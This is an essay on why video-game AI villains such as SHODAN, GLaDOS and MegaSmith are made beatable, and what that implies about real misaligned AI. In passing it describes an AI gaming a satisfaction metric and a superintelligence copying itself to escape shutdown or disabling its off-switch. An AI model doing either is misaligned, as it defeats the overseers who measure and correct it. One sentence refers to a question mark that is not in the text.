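# Beatable AI bosses in video games and what they teach about dangerous AI

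## What is a boss, and which machines count as AI antagonists?

In many video games, the player's enemy is an artificial intelligence that runs a space station, a laboratory or a mine on the Moon and tries to kill the player. Nearly all of these games let the player win. The machine has a spot that bullets can damage, or somebody finds its stop code, or it comes out for a final battle and loses. Games are one of the places where the public encounters the idea of dangerous AI, so this report asks where the convention of beatable AI enemies comes from and whether it teaches anything about real machines. Answering these questions requires some terms, mostly from games and a few from AI research.

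### The parts of a boss fight

A boss is a single strong enemy that the player must defeat to finish a stage or the whole game, whereas players can often run past ordinary enemies. In *50 Years of Boss Fights*, Daryl Baxter writes that towards the end of a level the player meets an enemy tougher than any before it, and the music and perhaps the background change. The final boss, at the end of the game, is usually the villain of the story.

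The win state is the condition that counts as the player's victory under the rules, such as checkmate in chess. In a game with a final boss, it is very often the boss's death, though some of the oldest examples have a different win state.

Most bosses have a weak point, the only part of the body that the player can damage. Designers usually mark it with a glow or a flashing light so that the player can find it. Jaroslav Švelch, in *The Strange Melancholy of Slaying Monsters*, discusses Shadow of the Colossus (2005), a game that consists almost entirely of finding and attacking weak points. The player hunts sixteen giants and must work out how to find and reach each one's "vitals", often by climbing its fur while it tries to shake the player off.

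Bosses also warn the player before a heavy blow by raising an arm, crouching or glowing. The warning for each attack is always the same, so a player who has seen it once or twice knows when to jump. Designers call this warning a tell, and say that the boss telegraphs its attacks. Finally, a player who loses can retry from a saved position with little or no penalty.

The first boss of Dark Souls (2011), a fantasy game by the Japanese studio FromSoftware, is a good example of how these pieces fit together. The player walks into a large hall holding the hilt of a broken sword, and a huge demon with a mace drops in. Attacks with the hilt barely lower the demon's health bar. According to GamesRadar's *The reason why boss battles will never die*, all but the most skilled players can only run away at this point. They escape through a side door, pick up proper weapons, and about fifteen minutes later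 reach a ledge above the same demon. The player can then drop onto the demon blade first, which takes away a large part of its health in one blow.

On the ground, the fight follows a repeating pattern. The demon lifts its mace before striking, which warns the player to roll aside or block with a shield. After the mace hits the floor, the demon briefly cannot respond, so the player lands a blow or two and backs off. The player relies on this moment of vulnerability instead of the weak point that other bosses have. Seth Killian, a designer whom GamesRadar interviewed, counts "brutal attack followed by briefly vulnerable period" among the standard tropes. A player who mistimes the roll dies, wakes at the last bonfire (the game's save point), and walks back to find the demon's health full again and its attacks unchanged. When the player eventually empties its health bar, the demon disappears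 and leaves a key that opens the door to the rest of the game.

Some bosses cannot be beaten. Baxter's example is Anubis, a giant robot at the end of Zone of the Enders (2001), which blocks every attack and throws the player's robot around until a cutscene offers the hero a way out. A game is unwinnable if its rules contain no win state, or none that defeats the enemy. Zone of the Enders is a borderline case because the player destroys many other robots before reaching Anubis.

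### From a dragon to a mothership

Histories of games generally name the Golden Dragon in dnd as the first boss. Gary Whisenhunt and Ray Wood, two students at Southern Illinois University, wrote this dungeon game for PLATO, the University of Illinois's computer network for teaching. They told the story to Baxter, who dates the dragon to 1974 in *50 Years of boss fights book exclusive*, a chapter of his book. But 1975 looks safer, because Whisenhunt and Wood worked on the game in both years and Whisenhunt remembers that the earliest versions had no dragon.

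Wood and Whisenhunt added the dragon to dnd because they wanted the game to have a high-score list, an idea they got after Wood set the top score on a pinball machine. dnd saved each player's progress, so players could keep adding to their totals forever, and a high score would mean nothing unless the game ended. They added an ending in which the player had to find a treasure called the Orb and carry it out of the dungeon, after which the character retired to a hall of fame called the Elysian Fields. They chose a dragon to guard the Orb because the Dungeons & Dragons rule book had one on the cover. They put 20 or 30 lesser monsters in front of it and set its health and damage at levels that Wood calls "ridiculously high". When too many players beat the dragon, they raised the numbers.

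So the win state came first, and the boss was added to make it worth reaching. Wood claims that every earlier video game ended only when the player died or quit. GamesRadar makes the weaker claim that few games of the time could end in a win.

After killing the dragon, the player still had to escape with the Orb, which attracted powerful monsters. One player wrote a poem about losing a character built over many hours to a "level 900 death monster" in sight of the exit. dnd's developers had invented a way to save progress, but that player did not get to retry.

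Bosses appeared in arcade games later, in 1980, perhaps independently. In Sega's Samurai, released that March, the player faces ordinary swordsmen and then a master. SNK's Sasuke vs. Commander followed in October with several ninja bosses, and Phoenix came out in December. In Phoenix, the player's ship shoots down waves of enemies and, in the fifth stage, meets a mothership almost as wide as the screen. GamesRadar calls this fight barely harder than the stages before it. Its purpose was spectacle, to attract players in a crowded arcade and bring in coins. Destroying the mothership returns the player to the first stage, and the cycle repeats endlessly. Phoenix therefore has a boss but no win state, and every game ends with the player's death, no matter how many times the player beats the mothership.

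Irem's Kung-Fu Master (1984) had a boss at the end of each floor of a temple, with separate health bars for the boss and the player, and many later games have kept that arrangement. The meaning of the word "boss" took longer to settle. Galaga used the word in 1981, but in 1985 a British reviewer of Kung-Fu Master still used it only for the last enemy and called the other bosses "super baddies".

### The character and the program

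In discussions of games, "AI" can mean two different things. An AI antagonist is a character in the story, an artificial intelligence hostile to the player or to humanity. An opponent program is the software that controls the player's enemies, whatever they are in the story. The Golden Dragon was controlled by a very simple opponent program but was not an AI in the story. A chess computer is an opponent program without a story.

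An AI character and the software behind it are easiest to tell apart in System Shock (1994), by the American studio Looking Glass. Its villain is SHODAN, the computer in charge of a space station near Saturn. In the story, SHODAN is a superintelligence that sees through the station's cameras, believes it is a god and has killed nearly everybody on board. In the code, it is a collection of triggers and prepared scenes. Austin Grossman, one of the designers, explains in Rock Paper Shotgun's *System Shock*, an oral history of the game, that the team put invisible triggers around the station. Each trigger indicated where the player was or what the player had just done, and the game responded with a comment written for that occasion. On one level, the lights go out as the player walks in, SHODAN taunts the player, and doors open on a group of attackers. It feels like an ambush by a mind that was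 waiting, but the designers planned it before the game went on sale. As Grossman puts it, "In a sense, SHODAN would represent us."

The programmer Marc LeBlanc says that the team wanted something closer to a dungeon master, the person who runs a tabletop game and improvises against the players, but they did not achieve it. They also dropped another scripted trick, an ending in which the game would have appeared to crash after SHODAN's defeat and ignored the player's commands, so that the player would begin to suspect that SHODAN had got into the real computer.

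Game makers choose a computer over a warlord as the villain partly for practical reasons. The makers of System Shock disliked the menus of canned questions and answers that games of the day used for conversation. Rock Paper Shotgun quotes the executive producer, Warren Spector, recalling how he and the project leader, Doug Church, solved the problem: "Why don't we just kill everyone so there are no conversations?" With everyone on the station dead, the game needed a killer, and one that talks over the intercom needs no animated face and never has to wait for a reply. In a PC Gamer feature on villains, the writer Tom Jubert says that when the player looks through the eyes of a hero who never speaks, the villain has to supply most of the game's personality. AI antagonists suit that role very well, so their use may have more to do with budgets than with anybody's view of artificial intelligence.

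Alien: Isolation (2014) has the opposite combination. Its enemy is an animal with no lines and no plan for mankind, but the program controlling it is far more elaborate than SHODAN's triggers. Clive Gratton, the game's technical director, told PC Gamer that the basic premise was "not to cheat". The software first analyzes the map for places worth searching, then sets where, how widely and how fast the alien searches. The alien slowly sweeps a large region if it has not seen the player, and thoroughly searches the surrounding part of the station if it has seen the player run into a room. When the player hears it overhead, it really is moving through the ventilation shafts, where it has a better chance of hearing the player. The same PC Gamer article describes a hypothetical SHODAN built this way, which would lock doors or drain the oxygen from a room by its own decision and not because a writer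 had arranged it.

So a game's having an AI antagonist says nothing about how capable its opponent program is. A handful of AI antagonists come up again and again in this subject:

- SHODAN, in System Shock, turns on the station's crew after a hacker, who is the player's own character, removes its ethical constraints. It goes on to threaten Earth.
- AM, in I Have No Mouth, and I Must Scream (1995), is a war computer that has exterminated humanity except for five people, whom it keeps alive in order to torture them. Harlan Ellison, who wrote the short story behind the game, invented it in the 1960s.
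- GLaDOS, in Valve's Portal (2007), runs an underground laboratory and guides the player through a series of tests in a polite voice before trying to burn her alive.
- HADES, in Guerrilla Games' Horizon Zero Dawn (2017), is one part of a system that people built to bring a dead Earth back to life. Its job is to wipe the planet clean if an attempt goes wrong, so that the system can start over.
- IDUS, in Capcom's Pragmata (2026), manages a mining base on the Moon and sends its robots to kill an engineer who comes to find out why the base has gone silent. An android called Diana has to hack the robots, by way of a small puzzle that the player solves in the middle of the fight, before their weak points open. A late turn in the plot shifts much of the blame from IDUS to another android.

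Some of these AI antagonists are bosses only briefly or not at all. SHODAN spends most of System Shock as a voice and a set of cameras, and the player fights it directly only at the end.

### What a real one would be

Two terms come from outside games. A misaligned AI is a real or hypothetical AI system that pursues goals its makers or users did not intend. For example, a program told to raise a company's customer satisfaction scores might learn to alter the scores instead. That program would be misaligned, even if it were otherwise harmless. A misaligned AI doesn't need hatred, a voice or a wish to rule, though AM and SHODAN have all three. A superintelligence is a hypothetical AI far better than humans at nearly every intellectual task. A system could be either one without being the other. The worry is about a system that is both, which is roughly what SHODAN is in System Shock.

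The complaint that beatable AI bosses give people the wrong idea depends on three claims, which need different kinds of evidence. The first is that games need enemies the player can beat, so the player's victory is a result of game design and not evidence about real machines. The second is that a capable misaligned AI would have no marked weak point, would not repeat its attacks until somebody learned them, and would not allow a retry. The third is that beating SHODAN or IDUS leads people to expect a real AI to lose as well. Game designers can assess the first claim and AI researchers the second. The third needs surveys and experiments, because the other two could be true even if players don't draw conclusions about real AI from games.

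## Why do games make their opponents beatable?

The game designer Raph Koster holds that a game is fun only as long as the player learns from it, so a trivial game and an impossible one are equally pointless. Isaksen, Togelius and colleagues (2016), in *Playing Games Across the Superintelligence Divide*, cite this as part of current thinking about game design, alongside a more formal idea from the AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber that a learner gains most from tasks it has only partly mastered. On this view, SHODAN and the Golden Dragon are both beatable because players would soon stop learning from an enemy that no amount of practice could beat, and would quit the game.

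That is a good reason to expect beatable enemies, but it isn't proof. People can learn a lot while losing, and some of the most popular games ever made always ended in the player's defeat.

### Obstacles that players choose

The philosopher Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as "the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles". His longer definition has four parts. The player has a goal that makes sense outside the game, such as getting a small ball into a hole. The rules allow some means of reaching it, such as hitting the ball with a club. They forbid better means, such as carrying the ball to the hole and dropping it in. The player accepts these restrictions because they make the game possible.

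The demon at the start of Dark Souls is a good example of this. Nobody needs the key it drops, and a player who only wanted to see the next room could download a saved game from someone who had already beaten it, much as a golfer could carry the ball to the hole.

Suits's definition requires an attempt, though, and people can attempt the impossible, so it doesn't rule out an enemy that always wins. But once players know they can't win, it is hard for them to keep trying. Suits also described open games, in which the players aim to keep the game going and no event counts as finishing it. Two people trying to keep a shuttlecock in the air, for example, have no opponent to defeat and no win state, and they may play happily for an hour.

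Jesper Juul, a Danish games researcher, begins *The Art of Failure* (2013) with a puzzle. People avoid failure in most of life, yet they seek out games, where they will fail again and again. His answer is that losing hurts because it shows players that they are not good enough, but it comes with a promise that they can become good enough with practice. An unbeatable boss that looks like an ordinary one breaks this promise. A player who dies forty times will treat each death as a lesson when there was never anything to learn. The game can still keep the promise by showing how long each attempt lasted, since fifty seconds is better than thirty even if nobody ever gets to the end.

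In *Games: Agency as Art* (2020), the philosopher C. Thi Nguyen argues that people in ordinary life take their obstacles as they find them, and most are too dull or too hard. A game designer chooses the goal, the player's abilities and the obstacles together, so that they fit one another. By that standard, an unbeatable enemy is a badly designed obstacle. But Nguyen also thinks that many players want to win only for the sake of the struggle. These players don't need to succeed, as long as they care about succeeding while they play. In party games such as Twister, for example, the fun lies in falling over, but only for people who are trying to stay up.

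So the theory supports only the claim that the player's effort has to make a difference, and killing the enemy is just the most obvious difference it could make. Designers disagree about whether a smaller difference is enough. David Sears, for example, disagreed with Harlan Ellison, who wanted a game that nobody could win.

### One villain with two endings

Lana and Lilly Wachowski ended the story of The Matrix twice, once for film audiences and once for players, which creators rarely do. Their villain, Agent Smith, is a program inside the simulated world where machines keep most of humanity, so he counts as an AI antagonist. By the end of the third film, The Matrix Revolutions (2003), he has copied himself over everybody else in that world. Neo, the hero, fights him, then stops and lets Smith turn him into another copy. According to *20 Years Ago, The Matrix Got an Entirely New Ending*,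 this allows Neo to overwhelm Smith from the inside, which destroys Smith and brings everyone else back.

Two years later the Wachowskis wrote and co-directed a game, The Matrix: Path of Neo, with the studio Shiny Entertainment. The player controls Neo through the main fights of the films. Just before the last fight, the game stops and two blocky figures in the style of an old Atari game walk onto a white background, sit down and talk to the player in the Wachowskis' voices. They explain "the big problem" they had in turning three films into a game. The Verge's *Watch how the Wachowskis changed the ending to 'The Matrix' trilogy* quotes Lilly Wachowski's summary: "in a video game, the Jesus thing is lame." SlashGear's *The Matrix, Queen, And An Alternate Ending With Mega-Smith* confirms that the scene is in every version of the game. When Lana starts on the philosophy of the films, the recording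 speeds up until she is done, and Lilly says she thought Lana wasn't going to do that.

After the speech, thousands of Smiths who have been watching the duel merge with cars and pieces of buildings into one giant Smith in giant sunglasses, whom the developers called MegaSmith. Neo flies at him and hits him until he overloads and explodes. The people of Zion, the last human city, celebrate to Queen's "We Are the Champions", which cost more than anything else in the game.

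Gabriel Rountree, the animation director, explained this ending in Polygon's *An oral history of Matrix video games* (2022): "We wanted a real boss fight." He said it had to top the film. In the same article, art director Chandana Ekanayake said the Wachowskis thought a Godzilla-like Smith would be more fun in a game. Shiny first tried to license Godzilla himself and build him out of Smiths, but the Japanese studio that owns him refused. *20 Years Ago* adds that the developers feared an anticlimax because the film's ending was ambiguous and gave the player nothing to play.

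That last worry seems the most important. In the film, Neo wins by giving up, and the audience loses nothing when he stops fighting because it was only watching. A player who has spent the whole game learning to dodge, block and fly would have to put the controller down at the decisive moment.

Smith dies in both versions, however, so the comparison can't show that games need a victory where films can do without one. But in the game, the player had to bring the victory about. This is close to what Juul and Nguyen would predict, and it is a narrower claim than "the enemy must be beatable".

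The comparison is also imperfect. The game came out after the second and third films had disappointed many viewers, and Ekanayake called it "almost like a reaction to how the movies were received". Rountree told Polygon that people want a happy ending, and that a surprise was welcome because everyone already knew how the film ended. In the earlier Matrix game, players controlled two minor characters. SYFY's *How the 'Path of Neo' video game was intended as an alternate ending* quotes Rountree as saying that the main complaint about that game was that fans wanted to be Neo, and that the developers wanted to be Superman too.

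The Wachowskis were joking, at least in part. *Matrix Games*, on the fan site Matrix Resolutions, reads the whole ending as a parody of boss fights, made to clash with the films as loudly as possible. A parody is still evidence that the convention exists, because it only works on people who know how games usually end. But nobody at Shiny tested a version with the film's ending on players, so Path of Neo is good evidence of what experienced makers believed players would accept, and much weaker evidence of what players would actually have accepted.

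### Opponents that are made to lose

The invincible army of Smiths also shows that a game has to simulate only a small part of a fictional enemy. According to Ekanayake, a PlayStation 2 could draw perhaps five or six full characters at once, so the programmers made most of the crowd out of flat pictures and simplified figures, which ran along prepared paths. Only four or five Smiths could fight at any moment, and the game created another when the player wanted to hit one further back.

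In *Good AI is Predictable*, the game developer Daniel Steckly (2016) writes that, to a designer, nearly all enemies differ from a pit full of spikes only in having more complicated rules. This is one developer's opinion, but it describes the usual arrangement clearly. The goomba, the walking mushroom that Mario jumps on, has no goals and no win state. Even a clever guard in a stealth game who searches for the player and catches him hasn't won anything, because the rules define a win only for the player.

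Steckly concludes that an enemy should be predictable and interesting to deal with, not necessarily hard to beat. If players can guess how a guard will react to a noise, they can trick him and feel clever. The guard also looks more intelligent, because his actions make sense. The method fails when the trick is too easy. Players of the fantasy game Skyrim discovered that they could put buckets over characters' heads, which Steckly thinks makes the program look stupid without making the player feel smart.

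Beatable opponents are harder to design in strategy games, because the program often has to play the same game as the human. In Civilization, the computer's nations build cities and raise armies under much the same rules as the player's. Soren Johnson, a designer of Civilization IV, discussed this in his 2008 Game Developers Conference talk, *Playing to Lose*. He distinguished good AI, which tries to win as a chess program does, from fun AI, which is meant to give the human an enjoyable game and may lose while doing so.

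His later article *AI Fallibility And The Chick Parabola* (2010) describes what happens when the opponent is too weak. The title refers to the critic Tom Chick, who noticed a pattern in his feelings about games like Empire: Total War. He disliked a game while learning it, liked it more and more as he came to understand it, and lost interest once he realised that the program played it badly. In Empire, the program couldn't organise an invasion by sea. Once players know that, they stop defending their coasts, England stops being a threat, and the rest of the strategy no longer works.

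So players want an opponent they can beat, but they also want to work for the win. Johnson advises removing whatever the program can't handle. Rise of Nations, a historical strategy game, solved the invasion problem by turning soldiers into boats when they reach the water. In the original Civilization, designer Sid Meier gave players nuclear weapons but didn't let the program use them. He reasoned that the weapons arrived so late that using them was only a bit of crazy fun at the end.

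Johnson also says that none of this applies to games in which the two sides play by different rules. In Super Mario Bros. or Half-Life the program is just "a speed bump", and the designers decide how hard it is to get past. The same is true of bosses. SHODAN and the player of System Shock follow different rules, so nobody had to write a program that could run a space station and then weaken it.

Some of Johnson's examples are out of date. He wrote that programs were hopeless at trust and betrayal, citing the board game Diplomacy as proof, but in 2022 Meta's program Cicero finished in the top 10 per cent of players who had played more than one game in an online Diplomacy league. Chess programs became strong much earlier. Designers used to hide their programs' weaknesses, but where programs are now strong, designers have to weaken them. A chess app on a phone, for example, has to play badly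 on purpose for its owner to have any chance.

They also manage how strong the enemy seems. Chris Butcher and Jaime Griesemer, who worked on the shooter Halo at the studio Bungie, told the 2002 Game Developers Conference about a playtest in which the team changed how much damage the enemies could take. Testers thought the tougher enemies were much more intelligent, although the same program controlled them. Players seem to judge an enemy's intelligence partly by how long it survives.

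Sid Meier described a similar illusion at the 2010 conference. When a game showed odds of three to one in their favour, players expected to win and felt cheated if they lost, though at fair odds they would lose one such battle in four. Meier's team shifted the odds towards what players expected. Many players of strategy games have therefore had better odds than the game displayed, as well as enemies weaker than they look. Being able to retry does more than either to make victory likely.

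Isaksen and colleagues assume that a superintelligence would beat humans at every competitive game of thought. They suggest it might still choose to play at a human level, just as an adult playing tic-tac-toe with a child will draw or lose on purpose to keep the child interested. It might even stage huge, city-devouring monsters for people to defeat together, like a parent playing the monster at home. MegaSmith is already a monster of this kind, made by a design team for people to defeat.

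They call the opposite case domination games, and their examples include hunting and bullfighting. The weaker side doesn't enjoy these games and may have no choice about taking part. By Suits's definition, only the matador is playing a game, because the bull did not choose to take part.

### Do players prefer to win?

In the largest test of Koster's theory, people almost always played longer when the game was easier. *Optimizing Challenge in an Educational Game Using Large-Scale Design Experiments* (2013), by Derek Lomas and colleagues, describes two experiments that varied the difficulty of an online mathematics game, one with about 10,000 players and the other with about 70,000. The versions that people played longest also taught them most slowly. Both results count against the theory, which explains fun by learning and so predicts that people should enjoy a game most at a middling difficulty,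 where there is plenty to learn and some hope of learning it.

Time spent playing is an imperfect measure of enjoyment, and a mathematics exercise is very different from a boss fight. It has no story leading up to it and no enemy that players have spent hours wanting revenge on. A final boss who fell at the first blow would probably annoy players, but the experiment didn't test this.

Juul reported a much smaller test in *Fear of Failing?* (2009), and his result is closer to what designers believe. Players who failed a few times and then finished his game rated it highest, while those who finished without failing liked it less. But Juul didn't assign anybody to fail, so these may simply have been different sorts of people. Skilled players, for example, are less likely to fail at a simple game and have probably played better ones.

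The two studies reach different conclusions about whether failing helps, but both find that success is attractive. Neither gives any reason to think players would enjoy an opponent they could never beat.

Ito (2026), in *Game AI Not Fun?*, studied a related question, whether people enjoy playing against a human more than against a computer. Ito found 20 studies that compared the two and combined 25 measurements from nine of them. Players with a human opponent scored higher on motivation, pleasant feelings and bodily arousal, by an average of 0.63 standard deviations (95 per cent confidence interval 0.32 to 0.94). If the scores follow a normal curve, a random player facing a human would score higher than a random player facing a computer about two times in three.

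The effects varied a good deal around the average. Those on arousal and pleasant feelings were very large, at 1.23 and 1.09, but they come from two and three studies respectively. Motivation was measured more often, with 11 measurements from eight studies, and there the difference was 0.44. That difference nearly disappeared in three experiments by Yokoi and Nakayachi about people who lose a logic contest to an AI. The differences in how many players wanted to challenge the same opponent again were -0.05, 0.05 and 0.19, all within the range of chance.

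In 11 of the 20 studies, the researchers deceived people about who the opponent was, and in 10 of them a computer played both the supposed human and the computer opponent. Much of the gap must therefore come from what players believe rather than how the opponent behaves. Most of the studies called the opponent a "computer". Only three used "AI", which Ito points out may mean something different to people now.

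None of these studies varied whether the opponent could be beaten, so the result doesn't directly settle anything about bosses. Ito lists the opponent's strength and the story around it among the things researchers still have to test. Beating a program means less to people than beating a person, and one guess is that designers learned long ago to make up for this with story. A villain like GLaDOS, who talks, insults the player and seems to mind losing, is an opponent more like a person.

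### Games that nobody wins

Space Invaders, which the Japanese company Taito released in 1978, has no win state. Rows of aliens march down the screen while the player shoots at them from below, and the aliens speed up as their numbers fall. When the player has shot them all, a new formation appears lower down, and this repeats until the aliens win or the player stops playing.

In Atari's bleak Missile Command (1980), the player defends six cities against falling missiles with a limited supply of rockets, and the missiles come faster with each wave. The game ends when the last city is destroyed and the player has none in reserve, and the screen reads "The End" instead of the usual "Game Over".

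Both games were enormous successes, so players will accept an enemy they can't defeat. But the enemy in Space Invaders is unbeatable only as a whole. Each alien dies from a single shot, and a beginner can clear the first formation within a few tries. The score goes up with every hit, and the best score so far stays at the top of the screen. In Missile Command, the cities that survive a wave earn extra points, and enough points buy back a lost city. Juul calls the aim in such games an improvement goal, since players try to beat their own best score or somebody else's. These games are also close to Suits's open games, because the point is mostly to last longer.

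Part of the reason is money. Arcade owners earned money per coin, so each game had to end eventually, but a player who lost too quickly wouldn't put in another coin. Gradually rising difficulty solved both problems, and letting players win in the end would have added little revenue. People who buy a game to play at home have already paid. They have probably been promised a story and want to find out how it ends.

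A game needs a goal the player can reach and some visible sign of getting closer to it. In Space Invaders, that goal can be clearing the next formation or beating yesterday's score. A beatable final enemy becomes important when the story has a villain, because a high score doesn't resolve the threat that a villain like SHODAN poses to Earth. Even then, a designer could let the player win by escaping or saving somebody, and leave the machine running. Most don't, and Path of Neo suggests how strong the habit is, because its makers still felt they owed the player a fight even though the film's ending already destroyed the villain.

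## What makes a fictional superintelligence beatable?

A boss like the Golden Dragon can be strong and stupid, but a superintelligent villain has to seem brilliant and still be beatable. SHODAN supposedly watches every room of its space station, commands the robots and controls the doors, yet it has to lose to one person who starts the game with a lead pipe. Making such a villain less intelligent would ruin it, so designers tend to leave the mind alone and restrict everything around it, such as where it lives, what it notices and whether its victories last. The same few restrictions appear in many games, and each depends on an assumption about the machine. Game designers never had to determine whether real AI systems have such weaknesses.

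### The usual weaknesses

Most AI antagonists live in one place. GLaDOS hangs from the ceiling of a single room, IDUS runs a base on the Moon, and SHODAN sits in the station's mainframe computers. Their voices or robots are everywhere, though, because players should hate the villain for hours before they meet it. GamesBeat's *Proper Villainy*, an essay on game design, recommends an antagonist who is always present but whom the player can't physically reach until the climax, and its examples include Portal and System Shock 2. This arrangement only works if the AI can't leave, because a program that could copy itself to a second computer would survive anything the player did to the first one.

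A boss with a weak point can be beaten because destroying that one part is fatal. The machine has neither covered the part nor built a spare, though it presumably knows its own design better than the player does. The glow that marks the spot is even stranger, since it helps only the attacker.

Designers have a good reason to keep the glow, however. In a discussion of boss fights on the site Tap-Repeatedly, the critics Dix and Steerpike bring up Psycho Mantis, a psychic in Metal Gear Solid (1998) who reads the player's moves and dodges them. The solution is to move the controller to the second player's socket. Mantis isn't an AI, but an enemy who knows what the player will do next poses the same design problem. Dix notes the risk that players who never think of such a clever solution can't beat the boss. Metal Gear Solid's designers guarded against this by having the hero's commander radio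 a hint.

An off-switch or self-destruct code can defeat a superintelligence only if its makers installed one and the machine never disabled it, despite having months alone and robots to do the work. Writers like the device because a player who can't outshoot a space station can still search for a code.

Villains that talk give away information. Dix and Steerpike show this with a boss they designed, a criminal who knows what equipment the player is carrying. When he scoffs, "You're going to blow that up… how exactly?", an alert player learns what he expects and can try something else. Players similarly learn from SHODAN's taunts that she has a plan and sometimes that it is going badly. A machine that behaves like this either cares more about having an audience than about winning or can't imagine that talking will hurt it.

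Enemies in games also arrive a few at a time, weakest first. Players rarely question this because it is how games get harder. Inside the story, though, it means a machine with an army sends two robots, then three, then one with a bigger gun. Either the machine hasn't noticed the player or it doesn't think one human is worth a larger attack.

Often somebody with inside access helps, such as an employee with the plans or a friendlier AI. An ordinary person can understand a superior machine because someone who already understands it tells them what to do. The helper has to be competent, still connected to the machine's systems, and honest. System Shock 2 (1999) deceives players who assume the helper is honest. A voice claiming to be a scientist guides the player through a captured starship by radio, until the player finds the scientist long dead and learns that the AI SHODAN has been impersonating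 her.

Retries are rarely part of the story. When the player dies and reloads, the game undoes the villain's victory. Even a boss with no weak point and perfect concentration would eventually lose to a patient player if each attempt had some chance of success and the boss couldn't remember the earlier ones.

### SHODAN saves the best plan for last

System Shock uses nearly all of these devices, and its writers clearly noticed some of the holes.

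In 2072, Edward Diego, an executive of the company that owns the station, catches a hacker stealing files and offers to drop the charges if the hacker removes SHODAN's ethical constraints. The hacker agrees, receives a neural implant in return, and spends six months in a coma recovering from the surgery. Meanwhile SHODAN takes over the station and kills the crew or turns them into mutants and cyborgs. It does not kill the unconscious hacker, an oversight the whole game depends on.

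When the hacker wakes up, Rebecca Lansing, a counter-terrorism consultant working for the company, makes contact from outside and explains what SHODAN is planning. There are three plans against Earth, and the player stops them one by one:

- SHODAN charges the station's mining laser to destroy the major cities. The hacker fires it into the station's own shields, which wrecks it.
- SHODAN prepares to seed Earth with the virus that mutated the crew. The hacker jettisons the chambers in which it grows.
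- SHODAN starts uploading itself to Earth's computer networks. The hacker destroys the four antennas that carry the signal.

Each of SHODAN's three plans has a single countermeasure, and SHODAN starts each plan only after the previous one has failed. It would have won while the hacker was still asleep if it had tried all three in the first week.

The upload is the most interesting of the three because the rest of the game depends on SHODAN existing only on the station. Blowing up the station would be useless once there was a copy on Earth, so the writers made the upload an emergency, but they also had to make SHODAN leave it until last.

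Lansing then gets permission to destroy the station. The hacker finds the codes, starts the self-destruct sequence and runs for the escape pods. SHODAN finally behaves like a good strategist. It blocks the pod's launch and prepares to detach the bridge, which contains its computers, so that the explosion will kill the hacker and leave SHODAN unharmed. The hacker reaches the bridge just before it separates. A technician gets past SHODAN's jamming and explains that powerful shields protect the mainframe, so the hacker can only attack it through cyberspace, a virtual world the hacker has already visited through terminals around the station. The hacker enters it and destroys SHODAN.

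The self-destruct doesn't kill SHODAN, and bullets wouldn't either. The writers had ruled out the obvious ways to win, so they had to create a place where SHODAN has a body that the player can shoot. Half of the development team opposed setting the fight there.

System Shock explains within its story why the player can retry after dying. Most levels of the station contain a machine that turns corpses into cyborgs for SHODAN's army. If the player finds the machine and flips a switch, it instead revives the player after every later death on that level, and SHODAN never flips the switch back.

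The villain's madness also helps make it beatable. In the CD edition, which added spoken dialogue, the sound designer Greg LoPiccolo gave SHODAN's voice a few glitches at the start and more as the game went on, until it sounded like a mind falling apart. The player hears the enemy getting weaker, much as a health bar would show it. Warren Spector said SHODAN "deserves better than" insanity, and a third game he later worked on, announced in 2017, would have treated her as highly intelligent instead.

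### Why Nightdive redid the last fight

Nightdive's 2023 remake of System Shock changed the ending so that the hacker wins by restoring SHODAN's ethical constraints, which makes it docile again. The original team had wanted to offer this as a choice but found it too difficult to build. This ending treats dangerous AI more thoughtfully than an explosion would, because it undoes the act that caused the trouble, but players still disliked the fight.

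In PC Gamer's *The System Shock remake is getting a massive patch*, Nightdive founder Stephen Kick explains why players complained about the final boss fight. They had spent the whole game collecting weapons and equipment for a big battle, then everything disappeared and they were left with one gun for what Kick admits was "a minigame". The rules also differed from those of the earlier cyberspace sections, so practice there helped less than it should have. Rock Paper Shotgun's *System Shock remake's next update will rework the final boss battle* calls the fight one of the most dated parts of System Shock and says big bosses in both System Shock games tend to turn them into a different type of game.

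The publisher's press release, Plaion's *MAJOR CONTENT UPDATE AVAILABLE NOW ON PC* (2024), dates the revised ending to 11 April 2024. The fight now has four stages. In the first three, the player lures SHODAN's beams into generators, which release an object to throw at SHODAN, and each stage supplies a new gun. In the first version, players who died could respawn on the spot without limit, so nobody could lose. At least on the hardest setting, the new version allows one life and no saving between stages.

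That question mark is almost the only sign of doubt about whether SHODAN really loses. Kick describes players complaining that their preparation hadn't counted, which has nothing to do with whether a superintelligence would fall to a hacker with a virtual gun. The studio responded with better weapons and a real chance of losing, which improve the boss fight but don't make SHODAN any cleverer.

System Shock 2 undoes the first game's victory. SHODAN turns out to have survived in one of the virus chambers that the hacker jettisoned to stop its second plan. The new hero makes an uneasy alliance with SHODAN against its own rebellious creations, is betrayed, and destroys SHODAN's core, but SHODAN then turns up in the body of a woman who had left by escape pod. Villains this popular are usually brought back, so series with AI antagonists sometimes end up portraying an AI's ability to survive through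 copies more realistically than their first games did.

### GLaDOS supplies the weapon

Portal gives the player a device that makes two linked holes in walls, floors or ceilings. Whatever goes into one comes out of the other at the same speed. GLaDOS, the game's AI, provides the device for a series of puzzle rooms and talks throughout. After the last room, a moving platform carries the player's character, Chell, towards a fire. The player uses the portals to escape, and GLaDOS, which had expected Chell to die, asks what she is doing.

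From then on the player moves through the service corridors and abandoned offices behind the test rooms. In *Death To The Author*, Monforton compares villains like GLaDOS to authors. They build the maze, comment on the player's progress, and taunt confidently until the player finds a gap in the design and gets behind the walls. The comparison explains well why the escape feels like outwitting somebody. But a reader commenting on the article objected that the player undermines the structure by following it exactly, since the designers made the gap as well as the wall. This matters for the question of superintelligence because GLaDOS's apparent mistake is a ledge that Valve placed within reach of the platform.

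At the end of the corridors the player enters a large chamber where GLaDOS hangs from the ceiling. The fight goes like this:

1. A round metal core drops off GLaDOS. The room has an incinerator, and the player throws the core into it, because there is nothing else to do with it.
2. It was the morality core. The scientists had installed it after GLaDOS flooded the laboratory with neurotoxin. With the core gone, GLaDOS turns the gas on again, and a countdown of a few minutes starts.
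3. A rocket turret rises from the floor and fires at the player, who places the portals so that a rocket enters one and comes out of the other facing GLaDOS.
4. The hit knocks off another core. The player has to reach it, sometimes with a tricky jump through the portals, and burn it.
5. After two more cores have gone the same way, GLaDOS breaks up and the chamber explodes.

GLaDOS can't move, its parts come off, and the furnace that destroys them is in the same room. Its worst mistake is leaving the rocket turret on, because the player has no other way to hit it. If GLaDOS switched the turret off, it could win by waiting for the gas. The mistake is obvious, but the player couldn't win without it. In both Portal and System Shock, the player's own character removes the machine's safety device, though only the hacker in System Shock knows beforehand what the device does.

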